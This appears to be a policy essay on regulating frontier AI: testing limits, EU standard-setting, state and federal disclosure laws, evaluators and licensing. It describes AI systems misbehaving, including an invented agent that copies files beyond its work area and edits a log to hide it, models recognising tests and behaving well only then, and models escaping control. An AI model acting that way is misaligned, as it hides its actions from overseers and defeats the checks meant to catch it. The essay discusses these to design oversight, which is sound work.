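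Part of the difficulty is that ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a model fails with probability *f* on each attempt, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *f* is below some level *p*, testers need about 3/*p* tests without a failure. Showing that a model fails less than once in a thousand attempts therefore takes about 3,000 tests, and less than once in a million takes about 3 million. Testers can automate millions of short questions, but a test in which an agent works for several hours costs far more to repeat.

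The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that detects it is being tested might behave well 3 million times in the laboratory and differently in real use. Two laboratories could then run the same test, get the same reassuring result and both be wrong. Publishing the test in a standard also lets developers train their models to pass it.

The usual reply is that a standard can be written before the science is complete. A committee could standardise how evaluators report a test before anyone agrees on what counts as passing. Evaluators would state how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, whether its safeguards were switched on and how hard they tried to draw out its abilities. Readers could then compare different developers' results, which is often impossible now. The committee could also describe how to build and run a test while keeping the questions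 secret.

JTC 21 intends to start revising its fast-tracked standards as soon as it publishes them. But if a revision takes even half as long as the first version did, several generations of models will appear in the meantime. This is a good reason to put lasting instructions, such as what to record, into the standard and leave the choice of tests to a body that can change them within weeks.

It would be a mistake to expect the same from a performance limit, because a number that nobody can measure reliably offers no protection.

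### Who writes the rules

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted JTC 21 to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and it wanted consultants to name their clients. The Commission replied that, according to a survey, campaign groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. It added that companies have technical knowledge that standards require and are the main users of standards.

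The survey doesn't settle the matter, because only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered, and ETUC acknowledges that they may not be representative. If 74 of those who answered, just over half, came from outside industry, and all 49 who didn't answer worked for companies, then people from outside industry would make up only 38% of the 195. That is the extreme case, but nobody outside the committee can check how close it is to the truth. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert.

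Numbers are also a poor guide to influence. A large company can pay an employee to attend every meeting and draft text for years, while a trade union's expert may have several other committees to follow. The EU subsidises some of the weaker parties, giving the consumer group ANEC about €1.37 million a year on average and the trade union confederation ETUC about €366,000 for their work on standards of every kind. An association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards. ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the start and pressed for clear requirements to protect consumers, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

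National bodies, rather than individual experts, cast the votes, and they rejected the first draft of EN 18286, so they don't automatically approve what the working group sends them. The charge of domination is therefore unproven. The committee could answer it with little effort by publishing its members' employers.

### Delegating questions of rights and risk

A balanced committee might still be the wrong body for some decisions. Suppose 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women apply for jobs, and hiring software rejects 100 of the men and 120 of the women. Engineers can say how to measure that gap of two percentage points and how confident to be that it isn't due to chance. But they have no special authority to decide whether employers may use software that rejects 20 more women than men, because that is a question about equality. JTC 21's draft on risk management raises the same problem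 because it covers threats to fundamental rights and includes methods for deciding whether a company has reduced risk to an acceptable level.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In March 2024, after the Commission had refused to give copies of standards to two non-profit organisations, the Court held that the public interest in reading harmonised standards overrides the copyright in them (Euronews, 2024). The Commission argues that this right does not extend to drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. The Court has not decided that point, according to the European Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. By the time a standard can be cited, though, the committee has made most of the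 choices that the public might want to influence.

Defenders of the system point to several checks on the committee. The legislature sets the essential requirements, anyone can comment during the enquiry, and the Commission reviews the result. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard even after it has been cited. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of the standards meaningful, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

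These checks work well for technical details but less well for value judgments. The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the text meets the legal requirements, and many different levels of risk could meet a requirement to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level. Legislators could set the level themselves and leave the committee to work out how to test for it. They seldom do, perhaps because they would have to take responsibility for an unpopular limit.

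The delegation goes further for frontier models, because under the Code of Practice each developer must define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, including the risk that people lose control of its model. In JTC 21, trade unions take part and national bodies can vote down a draft. Neither check applies when a developer sets its own criteria, although the AI Office can challenge its reasoning.

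## Disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation

A regulator can challenge a developer's view of acceptable risk only if it knows what the developer is doing, and most of that information stays inside the company. Disclosure laws are meant to bring it out through published safety frameworks, reports on new models and incidents, whistleblowers, and outside testing. In a later lawsuit, a court may use the same material to judge whether the developer took reasonable care.

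An invented case helps show what disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation can each catch. A developer uses an AI agent to help train its next model. The agent copies files out of its assigned work area, then edits a log to hide this. A week later, a data centre engineer notices that two records don't match. Nobody has been harmed, and the company would rather fix the problem quietly.

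### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, which results would lead them to act, and how they protect their models from theft. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. Outsiders could learn from the framework whether the company in the invented case had promised to monitor the agents it uses internally.

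A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments in the report and disclose how far it used outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require it to use any. This report might never mention the agent, since the company may not intend to release it. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

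The developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts as an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk has increased that much, and could decide that a few copied files don't qualify. The theft of a model counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could steal one without the developer having to report an incident.

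SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and tell the employee every month what they have done in response. The engineer who found the mismatch maintains a data centre, so she would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

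New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments the following March. The amendments brought the law close to California's SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing operations and revenue. The main differences are that developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and that fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The amended law has no whistleblower section.

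Illinois has since enacted a third law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This repeats the argument for process rules, and it assumes that somebody reads the disclosures and can act on them.

### The FRONTIER Act

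Congress had not passed a comparable law by December 2026. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The release came days after President Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also incorporated bills on cybersecurity, education, fraud, whistleblowers and data centre energy use, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

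On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject. But in mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

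The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House, would give its reporting and rule-making powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Every developer above 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Large developers would also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register with the government and send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed evaluator.

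| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act, July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Not enacted |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of a model that injures nobody | Not a reportable incident | Depends on the definition of harm | Reportable |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Highest ordinary fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

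The July bill defines an incident more broadly than California does, counting any theft of a model and any "loss of control", a term the bill doesn't define. In the hypothetical case, the developer would have three days to report instead of fifteen. But it could still argue that it never lost control of the agent and that the edited log did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe.

The engineer could report the incident herself, since the bill would let members of the public submit reports confidentially. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore hers. The bill would not prohibit the company from firing her for sending it.

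With daily fines, a developer that published its framework 100 days late could owe $100 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Even so, $100 million is only 0.2% of the assets of a $50 billion company. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes penalties that depend on a developer's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

### Audits and licensed evaluators

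The yearly audit in the July bill checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But a company whose framework promised very little could pass easily if the government's minimum requirements for frameworks were weak.

For the largest developers, a licensed evaluator would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It would see unredacted records and, at least every six months, send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model.

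The bill's test for adequate safeguards is permissive, because it accepts them whenever a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected harm is $50 billion, so it passes. If a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk, the Hand formula would require it, since it would prevent $25 billion of expected harm, but the bill would not, since the model already passes without it.

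A developer that received a bad report would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do. The evaluator would then have a week to say whether that was adequate, and the developer would have to include the evaluator's opinion in a report to the government. The bill sets fines for failing to respond, but it does not clearly require the developer to carry out the evaluator's recommendations.

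The bill also protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. People could sue only over death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A hospital that lost $20 million because an evaluator was careless could recover nothing from the evaluator. Without some protection, few organisations would risk bankruptcy to inspect a frontier developer. But this immunity removes most of the financial reason for evaluators to be careful, so their main reason would be to protect their licence and reputation.

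### The November revisions

*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, August 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models in response to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revisions cover near misses, assigned evaluators, corrective orders, an Office of AI Security and stronger state laws. Most address weaknesses in the July bill.

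Reporting near misses would help with cases like the agent that edited its log. Serious accidents are rare, so a regulator that hears only about those has little to learn from. If a hundred agents get around their limits for every one that does serious damage, reports on the hundred could reveal a common fault before the accident. Deciding what counts as a near miss is difficult. A definition that covered every blocked command would produce more reports than the regulator could review, but leaving the decision to the developer would repeat the problem in the July bill.

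Assigning evaluators would address a conflict of interest. Under the July bill, a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, which may expect to lose the contract if it is too strict. The rule against tying fees to findings doesn't remove that fear, because the developer can still hire someone else next time. Corrective orders would give the government an option between accepting a developer's excuses and restricting its model in an emergency.

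Three other representatives released an outline for a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with civil penalties. Rep. Sara Jacobs complains in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies write their own rules while their "models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further.

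### Preemption

Preemption means that a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and that Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject. States may add stricter rules when federal law sets only a minimum standard, but not when it sets a maximum.

In December 2025, President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and asked for a legislative proposal to override state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Illinois passed its frontier bill in 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

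The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it. The July bill is narrower, but its ban on state rules has no expiry date. The ban would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's targets.

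Because of the word "new," California might argue that SB 53 is an existing obligation and therefore survives the ban, despite the sponsors' aims as described in the summary. If the ban does displace SB 53, developers could be free of the state duties for a time before federal ones apply. Nothing in the bill delays the ban, but large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework, and the government would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports.

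Ordinary negligence law would probably survive, because the bill protects generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. California's whistleblower protections might survive too, since the ban covers developers' disclosures rather than their treatment of employees. State attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports and sue under the federal law, although a suit by the US Attorney General would take priority.

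The case for a federal ceiling is that a developer releases the same model everywhere, so fifty sets of rules would multiply its paperwork without making the model safer. That is a good reason to standardise forms and deadlines, but a weaker one to forbid states from protecting employees whom Congress has left unprotected. States can also correct mistakes while Congress is busy, which matters more for AI than for slower-changing technologies. A federal floor with one common reporting form would provide much of the benefit of uniformity and still let states add protections.

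### Who is covered

These laws would do little if they missed the most dangerous models. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all set their thresholds at 10²⁶ training operations. Yet Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

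A developer that has trained one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer, but most of these duties concern its frontier models. If its best model falls below the threshold, it may have no legal duty to publish a report on that model, and the public must again rely on it to do so voluntarily. Outsiders may not even know which models the law covers, because the registration form in the July bill includes owners and contact details but not the computing power used to train each model.

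Better training methods will make this worse. Suppose they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after. The July bill requires the Under Secretary to consider such progress when reviewing the threshold, but it only allows the threshold to be raised, so Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

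The rules also use money to separate large developers from small ones:

| Rule | Training operations | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, main duties | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Above 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | Above 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
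| Anthropic's proposal | Above 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion |

Revenue is easy to check, but it measures sales, which have little to do with danger. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, spend it all on training and sell nothing. It would escape the main duties in California and New York, as well as the FRONTIER Act's large-developer duties, which apply only to developers that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. Anthropic's proposal would cover the laboratory because meeting either threshold is enough.

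Spending is a better guide to what a developer is attempting, and it doesn't automatically fall when training becomes more efficient. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that tying coverage to research spending spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. The FRONTIER Act counts spending by affiliated companies together, so a developer could not escape coverage by splitting into subsidiaries. But a company that copied its rivals' methods cheaply could still build a dangerous model without spending $1 billion.

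A capability threshold would apply when a model could do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. This threshold is the closest to the harm the law is meant to prevent, and it addresses Newsom's objection that small models may be as dangerous as large ones. But someone has to test the model to find out whether the law applies, and a developer that tests its own model has a reason to test less thoroughly or not at all.

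Legislators can avoid this by using spending or computing power to decide which companies must test their models, and the models' capabilities to decide which ones face stricter duties. For example, a company that spent $1 billion on AI would have to test its strongest models, however much computing power they used, and would face stricter duties if one showed a dangerous ability. Regulators would also need the power to bring a cheap but dangerous model from a smaller company under the rules, and to raise or lower the thresholds.

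### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have begun to give outside evaluators access without waiting for Congress. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, states that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

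In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator inside the company is much more likely to learn about the agent that edited its log than one who receives a finished model a week before release. The inside evaluator can ask the engineer what she found and compare her account with the records. But access depends on the agreed scope, and an evaluator that OpenAI had invited to study a model's reasoning might never see the data centre's logs.

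The right to publish is also less useful if the company can remove the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed. The July bill would partly address this for reports by licensed evaluators. If the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was excessive, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. The Under Secretary could also ask for the full report and its supporting material.

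METR's presence at both companies suggests few organisations can do this work. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on whether there are enough licensed evaluators and how independent they are. Until there are more evaluators, one that has a dispute with a developer may lose much of its work, and a developer may struggle to replace an evaluator that has become too friendly with it.

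### When a model recognises the test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. This weakens any law that treats a good test result as proof of safety.

Suppose 10 out of every 100 models have a dangerous tendency, and a test catches 9 of them and never fails a safe one. Of the 91 models that pass, one is dangerous, or about 1.1%. Now suppose half the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it. The test will then catch only 4.5 of the 10 on average, so 5.5 of the 95.5 that pass will be dangerous, or about 5.8%. Failing the test still shows that a model is dangerous, but a model that passes is now more than five times as likely to be dangerous as before.

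A law can account for this by adding duties after a bad result without removing any after a good one. A developer whose model passed would still have to monitor it in use, report near misses and protect employees who found problems. Legal thresholds based on capability need the same caution, because a model that hid an ability during testing could stay below them.

Evidence from ordinary work then becomes more valuable. The agent that edited its log did so during a routine job at night, and the engineer discovered the edit by comparing two records. Evaluators could make similar comparisons if the law required developers to keep such records where their agents couldn't alter them.

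## Licensing and the power to stop a model

An evaluator who learns that an agent has edited its own log can report this, but the disclosure laws of California and New York allow the developer to keep using the agent in the meantime. Licensing would require the developer to get permission before using it. Short of a ban, licensing is the strictest rule a government can impose before harm occurs.

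Many proposals that people call licensing would only give officials the power to stop a model. Under a licensing system, a developer has to show that a model is safe enough before it can be turned on. If officials only have the power to stop it, the model stays on until the government shows that it is too dangerous. The difference matters most when neither the developer nor the government can prove its case.

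### How a licence would work

Legislators would have to choose whether developers need permission to train a model, use it internally or release it. If training requires permission, officials can refuse before a dangerous model exists, but they have nothing to test and must judge the developer's plans, security and past conduct. If internal use requires permission, they can test the finished model before the company's own staff use it. If only release requires permission, they can draw on months of the company's experience with the model, but it will have been running without their permission during those months.

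The developer would then have to make its case. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, it could try to show that the model lacks the knowledge, using tests in which experts work hard to draw it out. Or it could concede that the model has the knowledge and show that its safeguards hold up against people paid to break them.

The evidence needed to stop a model depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the evidence leaves a 20% chance that determined users could get past the safeguards, a developer required to show with 95% confidence that the safeguards work could not sell the model. The model could be sold if the government instead had to show that the safeguards would more likely than not fail. The two rules give opposite results for any probability of failure between 5% and 50%, and estimates for a new model could easily fall in that range.

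Evidence may also be missing because the testers ran out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, would evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. But an agency with no deadline can refuse a model by never answering. A statute could require officials to list the missing evidence by a fixed date, and let the developer go to court if they don't.

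A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, came close to licensing. It would have banned developers from deploying a covered model unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme and handed over code, training data and the model itself on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It fell short of licensing because developers only had to take part in the evaluation, and could have complied even if the result was bad.

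Officials also need a way to withdraw permission. They would normally give notice and hear the developer first, but they would have to act at once if someone was using a model to attack a power grid. Suspension hurts customers as well as the developer. A hospital that maintains its computers with an AI agent would lose the agent as soon as the underlying model was suspended, so a licence might require the developer to keep an older, approved model ready to take over.

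### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors

Governments already license other dangerous products, as supporters of AI licensing often point out, but in each case regulators can measure things that AI regulators can't.

An American drug company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. It usually tests the drug on a few dozen people, then on hundreds and finally on thousands. Suppose 30 of 1,500 patients taking the drug develop liver damage, compared with 10 of 1,500 taking a placebo. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. The trial could still miss a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000, so the FDA keeps monitoring the drug after approval and can withdraw it.

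AI evaluators could run a similar trial on whether a chatbot gives good medical advice, but not on whether a model will escape human control, because they can't expose half the participants to that outcome. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring a drug's effect on the liver.

For aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that a failure which would cause a crash be extremely improbable, which its guidance puts at about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a prototype for that long. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails and combine the results. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only if both fail in the same hour, the chance is

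(1 / 100,000) × (1 / 100,000) = 1 in 10 billion.

Multiplying the parts' failure probabilities works only if the parts fail independently. An AI developer might use a second model to watch the first, but if it trained both on similar data, the same trick could fool both. Nobody can yet measure how often that would happen. Even in aviation, regulators can miss a design flaw. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing.

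Nuclear regulators license both the building of a reactor and its operation. Analysts trace how a broken pipe or a power cut could lead to a melted core and estimate the probability of each step. Even though they can measure temperature, pressure and radiation, the government's 1975 estimate of the accident rate seems to have been far too low. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that regulators also sort nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, and that AI has no such scale. The paper proposes that federal agencies publish one for AI within six months.

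A common scale would be useful, but six months looks optimistic. Officials can weigh the radioactive material in a building, but a model's danger depends on who uses it and with which tools, so a software update could move it up a category overnight. For now, an AI licence could mean only that the developer took the required precautions and that nobody found a disqualifying danger. Such a licence would be worth having, as long as the public didn't mistake it for the kind of assurance an aircraft certificate gives.

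### The government stops a model in June 2026

The United States has already stopped frontier models without a licensing law. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access anywhere in the world. *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Anthropic suspended access on 12 June. Developers seldom know their users' citizenship, so an order to exclude foreign nationals can force them to shut a model down for everyone.

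The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The episode shows that the government can act within days of a release, and why a developer might want a published procedure and review by a judge.

President Trump set up voluntary reviews in which the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Officials have no authority to approve or block a launch under these reviews (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). In October the administration still had not published its framework for AI models, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called a "de facto" licensing system. It was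 also unclear which models the framework covered. If the rules are secret, developers can't plan for them and outsiders can't tell whether officials favour some companies over others.

### Proposals before Congress

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would create a duty of care for AI developers. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

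Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October comes closer to a licence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says that developers should not release covered models until an independent audit confirms that the models meet federal standards, so developers would have to produce the evidence. NIST would write and regularly update the standards. But the plan depends on NIST writing measurable standards for dangers such as loss of control, which no standards body has yet done.

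Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the Commerce Department would have to go to federal court to block a model and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

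The word "imminent" excludes serious risks that continue for years without a disaster being about to happen. Suppose a model steadily helps people who want to make biological weapons, creating a 2% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. That is 200,000 expected deaths a year, yet Commerce might never be able to show that a pandemic was imminent.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge would be unlikely to ignore that harm, since Commerce would already have had to prove a catastrophic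 risk. But listing only the harms of blocking the model could lead the judge to give them more weight.

Hashim attributes the draft to a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. A hostile administration could use a stopping power to punish a developer, and an independent court is a good protection against that, but the court doesn't have to act first. The government could suspend a model for, say, ten days and then have to convince a judge to extend the order. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes roughly this approach by making emergency powers subject to prompt judicial review. The whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite its draft's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

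The SAFE AI Act would give the government emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that a separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to build a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies. The shutdown power would apply to systems that officials deem capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Capability is easier to show than imminent danger, but a model capable of great harm can still be well protected.

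The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of the "precursor" traits listed in the bill, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). With a list of traits, officials don't have to estimate the probability of disaster. But the list can also cover harmless systems, and Reason objects in its headline that the ban would criminalize AI already in use. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

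| Proposal | Trigger | Standard of proof | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Government judges an advanced model unsafe | Under negotiation | Government, with a challenge in federal court | Under negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of a defined catastrophe | Commerce must persuade a court that gives it no deference | Federal court | While the court's order stands |
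| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Not given in the sponsors' announcement | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement |
| Cantwell framework | Release of a covered model | Audit confirms that the model meets federal standards | Independent auditor | Until the model passes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or a listed precursor trait | The system has the trait | Congress, through the list in the statute | A ban, with a pause on advanced development |

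None of these was law in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, also still a bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes.

California may move sooner. In November the state released recommendations that include the power to order an immediate shutdown and to cap AI's self-improvement, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The post, from a risk-management blog, says that neither California nor the SAFE AI Act's sponsors have specified what evidence would count as an emergency. The criticism is fair, because without a definition set in advance, an official may hesitate too long or act on a rumour. A company that has never rehearsed a shutdown may also be unable to carry one out.

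### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act does not require a licence for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must manage and report serious risks, but they may release a model without waiting for approval.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

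These are stronger powers than any American agency has under a law written for AI. But the Commission has to find a problem before it can use them, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

### Models that developers use before release

Most of these powers apply at or after release, but developers use new models internally first. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it for research and applies in June to release it. Officials refuse in August. By then the developer has used the model for seven months to write code, perhaps including code for its successor, and has kept it on servers that a thief could reach.

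The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that a dangerous model is a risk as soon as it exists, because someone may steal it or release it by accident. It cites the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. It adds that developers may build dangerous models on purpose, to study how to make others safer. In September a coalition led by groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits and more scrutiny of models both before companies use them internally and before they release them. The coalition complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

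Licensing internal use is hard because it has no clear starting point. Training produces many intermediate versions of a model, and requiring permission to run each one would halt research. Even a safety test involves using the model. Regulators could instead let developers run new models freely in a sealed test environment and require permission before giving them internet access or authority over other systems. Under that rule, the developer whose agent edited its log would have needed permission before letting the agent help train the next model.

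The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to intervene even earlier, by defining systems too risky to build and requiring safety guarantees before development starts. But it also stresses that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after a model is in use. If developers can't predict what a model will be able to do, officials will struggle to tell from a training plan whether it is too risky to build. They could still use a training licence to check that the developer has adequate security and a plan for stopping if tests during training go badly.

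### Delay and errors

Licensing can fail by approving a dangerous model or by refusing a safe one. Suppose developers submit 100 models, two of them dangerous. If reviewers refuse 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, they will on average refuse 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, and approve 0.4 dangerous ones.

If each wrongful refusal costs society $500 million, the refusals cost $4.9 billion. If waiting for the review costs another $100 million per model, that adds $10 billion. Licensing is then worth its cost only if each dangerous model it stops would have done more than

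$14.9 billion / 1.6 = $9.3 billion

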